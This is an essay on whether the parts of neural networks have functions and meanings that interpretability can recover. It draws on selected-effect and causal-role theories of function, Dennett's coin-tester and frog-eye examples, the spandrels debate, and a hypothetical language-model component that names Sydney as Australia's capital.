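# Whether the Parts of a Neural Network Have Functions and Meanings That Interpretability Can Recover

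## What it means for a part of a network to have a function or a meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by looking for the mechanisms inside it. Researchers examine the parts of a trained network and assign each one a function, such as "detects curves" or "copies a name". Biologists similarly say that the heart's function is to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping sound just as regularly, but almost nobody would call that its function. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over what distinguishes a part's function from the other things it does. Their answers matter for neural networks because nobody designed the individual parts or specified what they are for.

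### Units, weights and training

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. Its smallest working part is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. The result is the unit's activation on that input. One common rule, ReLU, changes negative totals to zero and leaves all others unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

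Language models, which continue a text one word or word-fragment at a time, also have attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and brings information forward accordingly. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that together carry out some behaviour. "Component" covers all of these, as well as directions. The activations of a layer with a thousand units define a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular combination of many units.

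Units, weights and attention heads often don't correspond to any recognisable function, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, so researchers turned to directions instead. Williams and colleagues also complain, fairly, that the field uses the word "feature" for both the internal direction and the property of the input that the direction is supposed to represent.

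To set a network's weights, engineers choose a measure of error and a set of training examples. A procedure called gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. No one assigns a job to any unit. If a unit in the finished network responds to curves, it does so because the weights that produce this response lowered the error, or because they arose as a by-product of other weights that did.

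### Interventions on a small network

Researchers have more access to the inside of an artificial network than neuroscientists have to the inside of a brain. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note that researchers can record and alter a network's internal activity with almost no limit except the computation required, but that such access would still not amount to an explanation. A complete record of activations is only a very long list of numbers, so researchers intervene by changing a component and observing the output.

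For example, a toy fire alarm network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, for smoke, heat and a manual button. Its hidden layer has three units. Unit A adds smoke and heat, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its activation is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Unit B copies the button. Unit C computes the same sum as A. The output is A's activation plus B's plus zero times C's, and the alarm sounds when the output reaches 1.

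| Smoke, heat, button | A | B | C | Output | Output without A | Output without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last two columns show the effects of ablating a component, which means removing or neutralising it, here by holding its activation at 0. Without A, the alarm stays silent when there is smoke and heat, so A matters, while removing C changes nothing on any input. In the bottom row, someone is also pressing the button, and the alarm sounds with or without A. A researcher who had tried only that input would have wrongly concluded that A doesn't matter.

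Ablation shows that a component matters but not what information it carries. To find that out, researchers use an interchange intervention, which replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. On 0, 0, 0, the alarm's output is normally 0. Giving A the activation it has on 1, 1, 0 changes the output to 1, so the alarm sounds without smoke or heat. Giving A its activation from 1, 0, 0, which is 0, changes nothing. A therefore passes on the presence of smoke and heat together, but not of smoke alone. Replacing C's activation in the same way never changes the output.

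Interchange interventions, which Geiger and colleagues say are also called "activation patching" and "resampling ablation", also have the advantage of using only values that the component actually has for some input. Holding a component at zero may put it in a state that it never otherwise enters, and the resulting damage may reflect that unusual state more than what the component normally does.

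### Three accounts of function

Unit A does something, but asking whether that is its function could mean at least three things. For the heart, the answer is different under each meaning.

On the selected-effect account, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and breed, so a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such effects "proper functions", a term she defined in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. The account's main strength is that it explains malfunction. A heart pumps badly during a heart attack, but it is still supposed to pump, because its history has not changed. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* (Dewhurst and Isaac, 2020) describes versions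 of the account that go beyond genetic history and also count learning, the pruning of synapses and technological design as selection.

The selected-effect account has trouble with new traits. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini imagine a bacterium with a fresh mutation that lets it digest a new sugar. The trait helps keep the bacterium alive, but on this account it has no function until selection has worked on it for some generations.

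*Functional analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives a causal-role account of function, which does not depend on a part's history. An analyst explains a capacity of a whole system by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts, as one might explain an assembly line by listing what happens at each station. Relative to that explanation, a part has the function of doing something when it can do it within the system and the explanation is adequate and relies on the part's doing it. Performing the function need not help the system survive. Cummins argues that if flying became useless to pigeons, or even bad for them, people would still say that a function of a pigeon's wings is to enable it to fly.

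On Cummins's account, the heart functions as a pump relative to the circulatory system's capacity to move food, oxygen and waste around the body. But the heart also contributes to the body's capacity to make noise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Millikan objected that the account therefore cannot distinguish real functions from side effects. Cummins partly accepts this. He writes in a footnote that if psychologists ever explained some mental disposition by the heart's steady beat, calling the heart a noise-maker would not even sound odd. He sees less value in a deliberately silly explanation in which every organ of the circulation contributes its own sound to an overall "circulatory noise". The parts' capacities are hardly simpler than the capacity of the whole, or different in kind from it, so the analysis explains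 almost nothing, though Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree.

That admission leaves much to the analyst, as later philosophers have said explicitly. Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, calls functional description "ineliminably perspectival" because it depends on an observer's decisions about what matters in the system. But once the observer has chosen a capacity to explain, whether a given part contributes to it depends on what the part does. Galen thought the heart shunted clean blood past waste-carrying blood, and so, as Dewhurst and Isaac retell the story, he interpreted its central wall as a filter. Harvey thought the heart was a pump and saw what the muscles were doing. Their ideas of its function directed them to different parts, but Galen was also wrong about how the heart works.

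Craver holds that functions depend on the analyst's perspective, but he also treats the arrangement of mechanisms into levels, with parts inside parts, as a real feature of the world. Dewhurst and Isaac argue that these views are incompatible, because the choice of function determines which parts and levels an analyst finds. If they are right, an interpretability researcher who accepts that functions depend on the analyst must also accept that circuits do, or find a firmer basis for function.

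On the remaining account, a component's deployment function is what it contributes to the purpose for which people design, deploy or use the system. The heart's thump, for example, is useful to doctors, who listen for it with a stethoscope and are alarmed if it is absent. In the toy network, a technician who wired a lamp to the idle unit C would immediately give it a use. Cummins grants that people often identify a thing's function with its design or standard use, but he sets this sense aside, partly because intended and real function can differ, as in complex computers. Trained networks are another good example. They have designers and users, but also a training history that somewhat resembles selection, so philosophers dispute which account suits them.

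Evolutionary biology has terms that distinguish a part's history from its present use. An adaptation is a trait that selection favoured for its effect. Co-option, or exaptation, is the use of a structure for a new purpose when it arose for another purpose or for none. A spandrel is a structure that exists as a by-product of other features, without selection having favoured the structure itself. The heart's thump resembles a spandrel. If an animal came to use its heartbeat as a signal to its young, that would be co-option. Millikan classes exaptations and biologically useful spandrels as special cases of the functions that Cummins describes.

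### From function to meaning

Saying that a unit "detects curves" ascribes both a function and a meaning to it. In machine learning, "representation" often refers to any internal activation, which makes the claim that a unit represents something trivially true. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a stricter sense that could support explanations such as "the model judged the sentence ungrammatical because it took 'waltzes' for a verb". Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding offers these three conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition.

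Suppose engineers compare the activity of unit A with the property "there is a fire" on 100 occasions when nobody presses the alarm's button. There is a fire on 20 of them. A is active during 18 of the fires and inactive during the other 2. It is also active on 2 occasions when there is no fire.

The usual measure of information here is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

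I(fire; A) = H(fire) − H(fire | A)

H stands for entropy, or average uncertainty, in bits. Without knowing A's activation, the uncertainty about fire is about 0.72 bits. Knowing it reduces this to about 0.23, so A carries roughly 0.49 bits of information about fire. Researchers cannot calculate this by hand for a large network, so they train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the property from the activations. This works because, as Harding shows, a low enough probe error guarantees that the mutual information exceeds some threshold. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that a probe's score depends on the choice of probe and data as well as on the network.

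Unit C has the same activation as A on all 100 occasions, so it also carries 0.49 bits about fire, and a probe would do as well on C as on A. But C has no effect on anything. Correlation establishes only that a unit carries information, and many things correlate. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that, on a purely informational notion of representation, a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunshine.

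Ablating each unit separately shows that A meets the use condition and C does not. The intact alarm gives the right answer on 96 of the 100 occasions. Without A, it never sounds, so it is right only on the 80 occasions without a fire. Without C, it is still right on 96. Use is far harder to establish in real networks, because one set of activations carries information about many properties at once and nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding tests for use by reducing the information about a single property, relative to every plausible way of decoding it, while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and then seeing whether performance suffers.

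Correlation alone cannot determine whether a unit misrepresents something. On 2 of the 100 occasions, someone burns toast beside a hot oven, and A is active and the alarm sounds although there is no fire. If A represents fire, it is in error. But A also correlates perfectly with smoke and heat together, and if it represents that combination, it was right about the toast and will be right every time. An error requires a standard of correctness that differs from whatever the unit in fact responds to. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a neural response to a dog. The dog, the light reflected from it and the image on the retina all lie on the causal path to the response, and it is unclear why the response should be about one of these rather than another.

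Harding takes the standard of correctness from the task. An activation is incorrect when it leads the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property the input lacks, which usually makes performance worse. The toast case fits this account, because setting A to 0 on those two occasions stops the false alarms. Harding acknowledges, however, that the task is stipulated and that the resulting notion of representation is relative to it. If a baker installed the same device to catch scorched loaves, an alarm for burnt toast would be a success, even though every weight in the network would be the same.

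Some philosophers define representation without appealing to purposes. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: an internal state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. None of the four refers to error. Yetman also objects to tying representation to success, because a traveller who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using a map. The objection is good, but it does not settle whether unit A represents fire or smoke with heat, and Yetman stays neutral on what language models represent.

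### What is in dispute

People arguing about interpretability tend to conflate three questions that the toy alarm helps separate. The first is whether a component has a function or a meaning at all. Unit C has no function relative to the alarm's task. The second is whether only one description is correct. Unit A does something, but "fire detector" and "smoke-and-heat detector" both fit the tests. The third is whether the available methods can find the function or meaning. The researcher who ablated A only while someone was pressing the button missed its function. Analysts also risk finding functions that a part doesn't have. If they infer a part's job from how well it would do that job, they assume that the part is well built, and philosophers contest that assumption.

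One popular technique for extracting directions from language models yields more or fewer features, and coarser or finer ones, depending on settings the experimenter chooses. Many researchers consider this a defect in the method because they assume that a correct list of features exists and the method has missed it. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct list.

These disagreements reflect different general views of what functional claims are. Realists hold that functions are facts that don't depend on who is looking. The selected-effect account supports this view most clearly, because a part's history does not depend on anybody's interests. Realists should expect careful investigators with different aims to agree eventually. Cummins and Craver suggest instead that facts about function are relative to an interpreter, so a claim about function is true or false only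 once someone has said which capacity needs explaining. On this view, many disputes should disappear when the parties discover that they were explaining different things.

On the last view, a description only has to be useful. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's one "real" structure. This view is easy to confuse with the view that there are interest-relative facts, because both allow several good accounts of one network. The two views differ when two analysts try to explain the same capacity of the same network, and their explanations pass the same tests but are incompatible. Someone who cares only about usefulness can keep both explanations, while someone who believes in interest-relative facts has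 to say that at least one analyst is mistaken or that their question was too imprecise.

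## Who decides what a coin detector or a frog's eye is for

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that questions about function sometimes have no answer beyond the best available interpretation. His main example, from 1987, is the coin tester in an American drinks machine. He called it a "two-bitser", after the old slang for a quarter, or 25-cent coin. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester enters a physical state that Dennett labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. He asked what Q means, and whether its meaning changes if someone moves the machine abroad.

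### A coin tester goes to Panama

The tester responds to a disc's weight, thickness, diameter and material. Some worthless metal discs, called slugs, are so similar to quarters that they put the tester into state Q just as reliably. The owner would say Q means "this is a quarter" and the tester makes a mistake when it accepts a slug. But someone who knew only the physics could say Q means "this is a quarter or a slug of that kind", in which case the tester made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and Dennett thinks nothing inside the tester can solve it. The tester is a quarter detector only because the people who design, build, own and use it want it to detect quarters. They tolerate a few slugs because a better tester would cost more than it saved, so its poor discrimination is no evidence that they wanted something else.

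Suppose the tester ends up in a drinks machine in Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck a Panamanian coin, the quarter-balboa, from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins have different designs, but a standard vending machine responds to them in the same way. A quarter-balboa is a slug in the United States, but in Panama it is the coin the owner wants, and Dennett says that US quarters are now the slugs. The inside of the tester hasn't changed, and examining it wouldn't distinguish it from one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially. Whether US quarters are slugs in Panama also depends on the owner. A quarter-balboa was worth exactly 25 US cents, so an owner who didn't care which coin customers used would have no reason to call either one a slug.

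The first quarter-balboa after the move is harder to classify. The tester was used in the United States for ten years, and perhaps nobody has even reset its coin counter. Dennett's answer depends on how the tester got to Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects even the first one. If it arrived by mistake, its state means nothing until someone in a position to use the tester notices what it can do.

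| Situation | Coin | What the state means | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Quarter | "US quarter" | No |
| United States | Slug or quarter-balboa | "US quarter" | Yes |
| Panama, chosen for the job | First quarter-balboa | "Quarter-balboa" | No |
| Panama, there by accident | First quarter-balboa | Nothing yet | Neither |
| Panama, after someone adopts it | Quarter-balboa | "Quarter-balboa" | No |
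| Panama, after someone adopts it | US quarter | "Quarter-balboa" | Yes |

Dennett's opponents accept most of this for coin testers. When he raised the example with Jerry Fodor, Fodor called it irrelevant, on the grounds that a machine's states get whatever meaning they have from people. Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske held that human thoughts are different. On their view, there is a fact about what a thought means even if nobody can discover it.

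Dennett replies with a story about a person who wants to hibernate until 2401 and builds a robot to protect the hibernation capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans for four centuries, but his opponents would say its states have only borrowed meaning because it exists to serve the sleeper. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, Dennett describes human bodies as machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. If existing to serve something else makes meaning borrowed, then human meaning is borrowed too, and natural selection has no mind that anyone could consult about the original purpose. He concludes that when the evidence supports more than one interpretation of a biological part, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

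That conclusion is premature. Although natural selection has no intentions, selected-effect theorists such as Ruth Millikan take its history to be the deeper fact about function. Dennett therefore needs a case in which even the full history does not settle the function.

### What the frog's eye detects

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded signals from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of the frog. Some fibres fired strongly when a small dark object moved across part of the frog's view, and stayed quiet when the whole background moved. The researchers suggested that these fibres were well suited to detecting bugs. Around a pond, small dark moving things are mostly insects. But a frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed at it, and philosophers disagree about whether the signal from the eye is wrong in that case.

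According to Millikan, the signal means roughly "frog food". She starts with the parts of the frog that use the signal to aim the tongue, swallow and digest. Snapping in response to the signal helped ancestral frogs only when they caught food, so the signal is correct only when food is there. A pellet isn't food, so the signal misrepresents it.

Karen Neander thinks the signal means roughly "small, dark, moving thing". She starts with the detector. Selection favoured it for responding to such things, and it cannot respond to nutritional value at all. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so in her view the signal is correct and the frog is unlucky. An error would require something like a damaged cell firing at a large, still object.

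Fodor objected that selection cannot favor one of these contents over the other. Where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things and the food were nearly the same things, so a frog that snapped at one snapped at the other and left the same number of offspring under either description. Philosophers call two descriptions co-extensive when they apply to exactly the same things.

The usual reply relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a feature and selection *for* it. Hearts that pump also thump, so there was selection of both features, but selection for pumping alone. Two effects can therefore always occur together even though selection favoured only one of them.

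This works for hearts, but the frog is more difficult because both properties mattered. Size, darkness and movement made the ancestral eye respond, and nutrition kept the ancestral frog alive. Millikan and Neander can agree on this history and still disagree about which link in the causal chain the signal represents. Neander's choice helps explain how the frog's visual system works, and Millikan's helps explain why snapping usually benefits the frog. If that is the whole dispute, both can be right, because content is relative to what one wants to explain, much as Cummins says of functions. Neither would welcome that result, since each offers a theory of what content really is.

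Dennett also discusses the visual machinery in many animals, from fish to people, that is sensitive to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg asked what in nature looks like that, and the only good candidate he found was another animal facing the viewer. On this account, the detector's signal means roughly "someone is looking at you". Describing the signal as "symmetry on the retina" is safer, but it leaves out why the detector would be worth having. Dennett doubts, though, that anything could settle whether to call it a predator detector or a detector of predators, mates and rivals.

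### Why reverse engineering assumes good design

Braitenberg inferred what the detector was for by asking what it would be good for. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, claims that all interpretation of function works this way. For example, scholars concluded that the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek assembly of bronze gears found in a shipwreck, was a model of the planets' motions. They calculated how fast its wheels turned and found that such a model would have been accurate by the astronomy of its time.

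Medieval builders used a device called the cerce in making cathedral vaults, but historians have disagreed about what it did. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen objected that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it as staging would have left irregularities that the surviving vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template. Both men assumed that the builders' equipment was reasonably good at its job. Without some assumption of this kind, nothing could count against a proposed function. Dennett points out, for example, that if an object would have been bad at pitting cherries, that is a reason to doubt that it was a cherry-pitter.

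According to Dennett, an inventor does not have the final say over an artifact's function. Someone might try to build an alarm clock and produce something useful only as a paperweight. An artifact's function can also change. People now buy sad-irons, the heavy flat irons of the past, as bookends or doorstops, and Dennett remarks that they are much better at holding up books than at ironing clothes, at least compared with today's alternatives.

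The sad-iron also shows that good design is not enough to identify a function. An archaeologist who knew nothing of laundry might decide that people once made bookends with handles. To learn that the objects were irons, the archaeologist would have to know what the alternatives were at the time and what people did with them. Dennett mentions a real case in a footnote. Early humans made a type of stone "hand axe" for perhaps a million years, but it seems badly designed for holding and chopping, and William Calvin has suggested that they threw it. The poor design is a good reason to look for another use, but whether Calvin is right depends only on whether people actually threw the axes.

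Dennett describes the same method in biology. A biologist who finds that a bird lays four eggs supposes that four is better for the bird than three or five, and works out what would have to be true about food, energy and the chicks' survival to make it better. Biologists use the term adaptationism for the general practice of explaining traits as products of selection for their usefulness.

### Spandrels and stories

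Eleven years before that essay, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known attack on adaptationism in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The great dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four arches, and between neighbouring arches are four tapering triangular spaces, which they called spandrels. Each holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a figure below pouring water from a pitcher. Gould and Lewontin say that the spaces are a by-product of mounting a dome on rounded arches, and that the artists then made good use of them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor could think the spaces were made for them.

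Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of getting this order wrong. In their account, an adaptationist first divides an organism into traits and then explains each one as the best design for some job. If a trait turns out to be less than optimal, the adaptationist calls it a compromise that makes the whole organism optimal. Gould and Lewontin objected to the initial division as well as to the explanations. Asking what the human chin is for assumes that the chin is a distinct part, but it results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw.

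Gould and Lewontin's more damaging complaint is that biologists rarely test adaptive stories in ways that could refute them. They describe an experiment on mountain bluebirds in which David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male attacked the model and was also aggressive towards his mate. By the third, his aggression towards both had fallen sharply. Barash reasoned that males guard against adultery while they could still lose offspring to it, and relax once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male might simply have learned that the model was harmless. Barash had not done the obvious check, which was to show some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid.

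Another team repeated the work with eastern bluebirds and found no aggression by males towards their mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females were scarcer among eastern bluebirds, so males could not risk driving a mate away, and they counted both sets of results as support for evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin objected that a theory is no use if no careful study could contradict it.

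They also listed other possible explanations for a trait. In small populations, chance can eliminate a useful variant and make a harmful one universal. Even in general, a new mutation with selective advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* probability of spreading through the population, so chance eliminates about 98 of every 100 mutations with a 1 per cent advantage. A trait can also change because selection acted on something connected to it. Tyrannosaurs presumably used their tiny front legs for something, but their ancestors had longer ones, and the legs may have shrunk as a side effect of growth patterns that enlarged the head and hind legs. Related populations may also evolve equally good solutions in different ways. West Indian land snails on windy coasts develop thick, white, squat shells through twelve combinations of growth patterns, and it may be pointless to ask why one island's combination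 is better than another's.

A pattern in mollusc shells shows how a biologist could test for function. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher found the same V-shaped design in the ridges, grooves, colours and mineral structure of many groups. In some clams, the coloured version can't work as a signal or camouflage, because the animal lives buried or an opaque layer covers the colours. But in one species that lives on branching sea animals, the pattern does camouflage the shell, and it varies much less between individuals than usual, as one would expect if selection were preserving it in that species but not in the others. This is better evidence of function than a plausible story, because the pattern could have turned out to vary just as much where it works as camouflage.

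### Replies on both sides

Dennett answered that adaptationists assume optimality because they need some way to generate hypotheses, not because they think evolution produces the best of all possible worlds. He agreed that anyone can invent an adaptive story, and said that a biologist learns little if every prediction succeeds. When a prediction fails, the biologist can look for a factor that the story left out.

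This fairly describes how failed predictions can be useful, but it is also almost exactly the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised. Dennett doesn't say when the biologist should stop improving the story and consider that the trait may have no function. In the bluebird case, the missing experiment came from a rival explanation unrelated to the advantages of guarding a mate. *What is it for?* is a productive first question, but a biologist who never asks anything else will miss experiments like that one. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* instead recommends a neutral null hypothesis, under which researchers assume selection did not favour a feature until they have evidence that it did.

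Dennett also disputed the architectural example. *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives* describes his argument that the builders could have supported the dome on brackets, or on small arches across the corners. The curved triangles they built instead are correctly called pendentives. If the builders chose pendentives because they wanted surfaces for mosaics, then the surfaces were part of the reason for the design.

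Gould answered in 1997 with *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*. He defined spandrels broadly as "spaces left over", which includes pendentives, and insisted that their number and roughly triangular shape were inevitable whatever their structural properties. His biological examples include the masculinised genitals of female hyenas and a hollow in the shell that some snails use as a brood chamber. Above all, he wanted biologists to separate the question of why a structure arose from that of what it is useful for now.

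Gould is right about the shape and number, given a dome on pendentives, but that doesn't explain why the builders wanted pendentives. That depends on what the builders had in mind, and a surviving contract or letter could settle it. The dispute over San Marco is therefore poor support for the idea that there are no deeper facts about function, because each side has a view about what caused the building to look as it does, and either could be wrong.

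### Adaptationism since then

Biologists have accepted much of the criticism. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* reports that exaptation, constraints and spandrels are now part of textbook evolutionary biology. Olson (2019), writing forty years later, credits Gould and Lewontin with prompting biologists to study how development limits the forms an organism can take, which he considers a major advance in method. But he finds virtually no examples of spandrels in the primary literature and calls pendentives perfect examples of adaptation.

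Olson's count depends on a strict definition of a spandrel as an inevitable consequence of how an organism is built. Other researchers count any by-product of selection on something else. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* calls human brain size a spandrel because, in its mathematical model, the brain expands as a by-product of selection for ovarian follicles. Under this broader definition, a spandrel can still be useful, as the human brain is. The result depends on how accurate the model is, but it suggests that spandrels may be more common than Olson's survey implies if they don't have to be inevitable.

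Philosophers have divided adaptationism into several claims. Empirical adaptationism says that selection is the most powerful cause of traits, methodological adaptationism says that hypotheses about selection are the best ones to test first, and explanatory adaptationism says that why organisms fit their environments is biology's most important question. The claims are logically independent, but Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that arguments for the empirical and methodological claims rely on the explanatory one.

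One of her examples, taken from Mingjun Zhang, compares two populations in which the same trait spreads. In one, the best variant is present from the start and selection spreads it. In the other, chance must first carry a small group through a less fit stage before selection can favour the better variant. A model that includes only selection correctly predicts the final result in both cases. It explains why the trait beat the available alternatives, but it does not explain how the trait became available in the second population. Anyone who calls selection a sufficient explanation of both cases is assuming that the question that matters is why one available variant beat the others.

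This fits Dennett's position better than his own statement of it does. An adaptationist's choice of which question to ask first reflects what they find important. But whether chance carried the second population through the less fit stage is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on that choice.

### When a borrowed part gets a new function

Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term "exaptation" because biologists were using "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present role and for features that are useful now, however they arose. In their table of terms, which the linguistics blog hellog (2015) reproduces, an adaptation has a "function" while an exaptation has only an "effect".

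Co-opting a part for a new use doesn't by itself support Dennett's conclusion that nothing settles what the part is for. The panda's thumb, which he calls perhaps the best-known exaptation, is a wrist bone that evolution altered to serve as a thumb. In 1987 he wrote that it was no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb. He compared it to the coin tester in Panama and took both as signs that such parts have no settled function.

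Suppose the tester arrives in Panama by accident, accepts quarter-balboas for a month before anyone notices, and then stays in service for five years because the owner is pleased with it. Someone who thinks origins fix function will say it is still a quarter detector. Someone who thinks current use fixes function will say it became a quarter-balboa detector with the first coin, and a selected-effect theorist will say it became one when the owner decided to keep it. All three can agree about what happened and still disagree about which event gives a thing a new function. After the first month, only the person who thinks origins fix function still calls it a quarter detector. Dennett says the tester's new role might begin with only a "brief period of confusion or indeterminacy".

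Sober discussed the same problem for the first stegosaurus with plates on its back, supposing that the plates appeared by mutation and helped to cool the animal. He preferred to say that the plates became an adaptation only in later animals. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the plates could similarly have a useful effect first and a function later, once selection had shaped them for that effect. The boundary between the two may be vague, and in nature it may last for thousands of generations, but some cases still fall clearly on one side.

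A part may also keep its old function when it gains a new one. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue that biologists have been too quick to say that certain genes evolved to suppress cancer. Researchers discovered many of these genes by studying cancer and named them accordingly, which influenced what later researchers looked for. Fungi and plants have versions of BRCA2, one of the two well-known "breast cancer genes", that play a role in meiosis, the cell division that produces reproductive cells. Compton and colleagues think that selection favoured the general maintenance of the body's tissues and that lower cancer rates mostly followed as a by-product. But they accept that suppressing cancer is one way such maintenance improves fitness. If so, a gene such as BRCA2 may have no single function because it has several, which differ in importance and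 age.

Dennett gives another reason for denying that history settles what something is for. He imagines sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese dog, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which of them human breeders had shaped. The Martians might pick out the Pekingese because it is so unfit to look after itself, but they could mistake the swallow for a pet because it likes to nest on buildings. He concludes that selection by breeders may leave no certain marks. That is a good reason to expect some functions to remain unknown, but not to think that there was nothing to know, because breeders either shaped the animal or they didn't. His example of an inventor who tries to build a clock and gets a paperweight doesn't support his view either. It shows that intending a function isn't enough to produce one, which is consistent with the selected-effect account, since nobody kept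 the failed clock because it told the time.

The frog is a better case for Dennett, and it involves no change of use. Millikan's "frog food" and Neander's "small, dark, moving thing" would be rival accounts of what the frog's signal means even if frogs had always snapped at the same insects with the same eyes. The coin tester has this problem before it leaves the United States, where it responds the same way to a quarter and a good slug. There, the owner's wishes settle what counts as an error, because a slug costs the owner the price of a drink. Selection could have settled the frog's case in a similar way if ancestral frogs had often met pellets and been worse off for swallowing them, since frogs that could tell pellets from food would then have done better. With few or no pellets around, selection had almost nothing to act on, and even a complete record of frog evolution might not show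 which of the two the signal means.

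## Whether training or use gives a chatbot's parts their functions

If a part's history determines its function, the functions of a chatbot's parts should be easier to establish than those of a frog's. Engineers can keep a neural network's training text, its measure of error and copies of its weights from every stage of training, whereas nobody can rerun the frog's evolution. But like Dennett's coin tester, a chatbot also has owners and users, who may want something different from what its training rewarded.

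Suppose engineers train a language model to predict the next word of web text, and a company then uses it to answer factual questions. One component, K, becomes active when a text is about to name a country's capital, and raises the probability of the city that writers most often name there. That city is the capital for 95 of 100 countries and a better-known city for the other five. Australia is one of the five, since 60% of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" and 40% with "Canberra". When a customer asks for Australia's capital, K pushes the model towards "Sydney", and the customer gets a wrong answer. Whether K has made a mistake depends on what K is for.

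On the selected-effect account, K's function is whatever it did in training that explains why it is there. The usual training error for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word that came next. A model that gives Sydney 60 per cent and Canberra 40 per cent has an average error of 0.97 bits on the Australian sentence. A model that gives Canberra 99 per cent and Sydney 1 per cent averages 3.99 bits. Training therefore favours the model that repeats the common mistake. K's function is to supply the city that writers name, and it performed that function in this case.

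K's history is more informative than the frog's because, in K's training text, "the capital" and "the city that writers name" referred to different cities for five countries, and the difference affected the error.

On Cummins's causal-role account, K has a function only relative to a capacity that somebody wants to explain. K contributes to the model's capacity to predict web text for all 100 countries, and to its capacity to answer correctly for 95 of them. The account provides no standard for what K is *supposed* to do. On the deployment account, the company's purpose supplies that standard. The company wants true answers, and K helps by supplying capitals, but it gets Australia's wrong.

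| Account | What K is for | Is "Sydney" an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected-effect (trained on web text only) | Supplying the city writers name | No |
| Causal-role, explaining text prediction | Supplying the city writers name | No standard of error |
| Causal-role, explaining correct answers | Supplying the capital | No standard of error |
| Deployment | Supplying the capital | Yes |

Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system. If they are right, whether K represents capitals or only writers' habits also depends on which account of function we accept.

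### What training can favour

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a historical view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They ask how a model's activations could be about anything in the world when the model has received only text. Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem in 1990 by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words.

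Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, though the information may pass through a long chain. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written, and a language model is a further link in that chain. Second, the state must have a suitable history, because information alone doesn't determine what counts as an error. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so, and they therefore misrepresent when they fire without an edge. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they state the historical condition more exactly, saying that selection must have favoured the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

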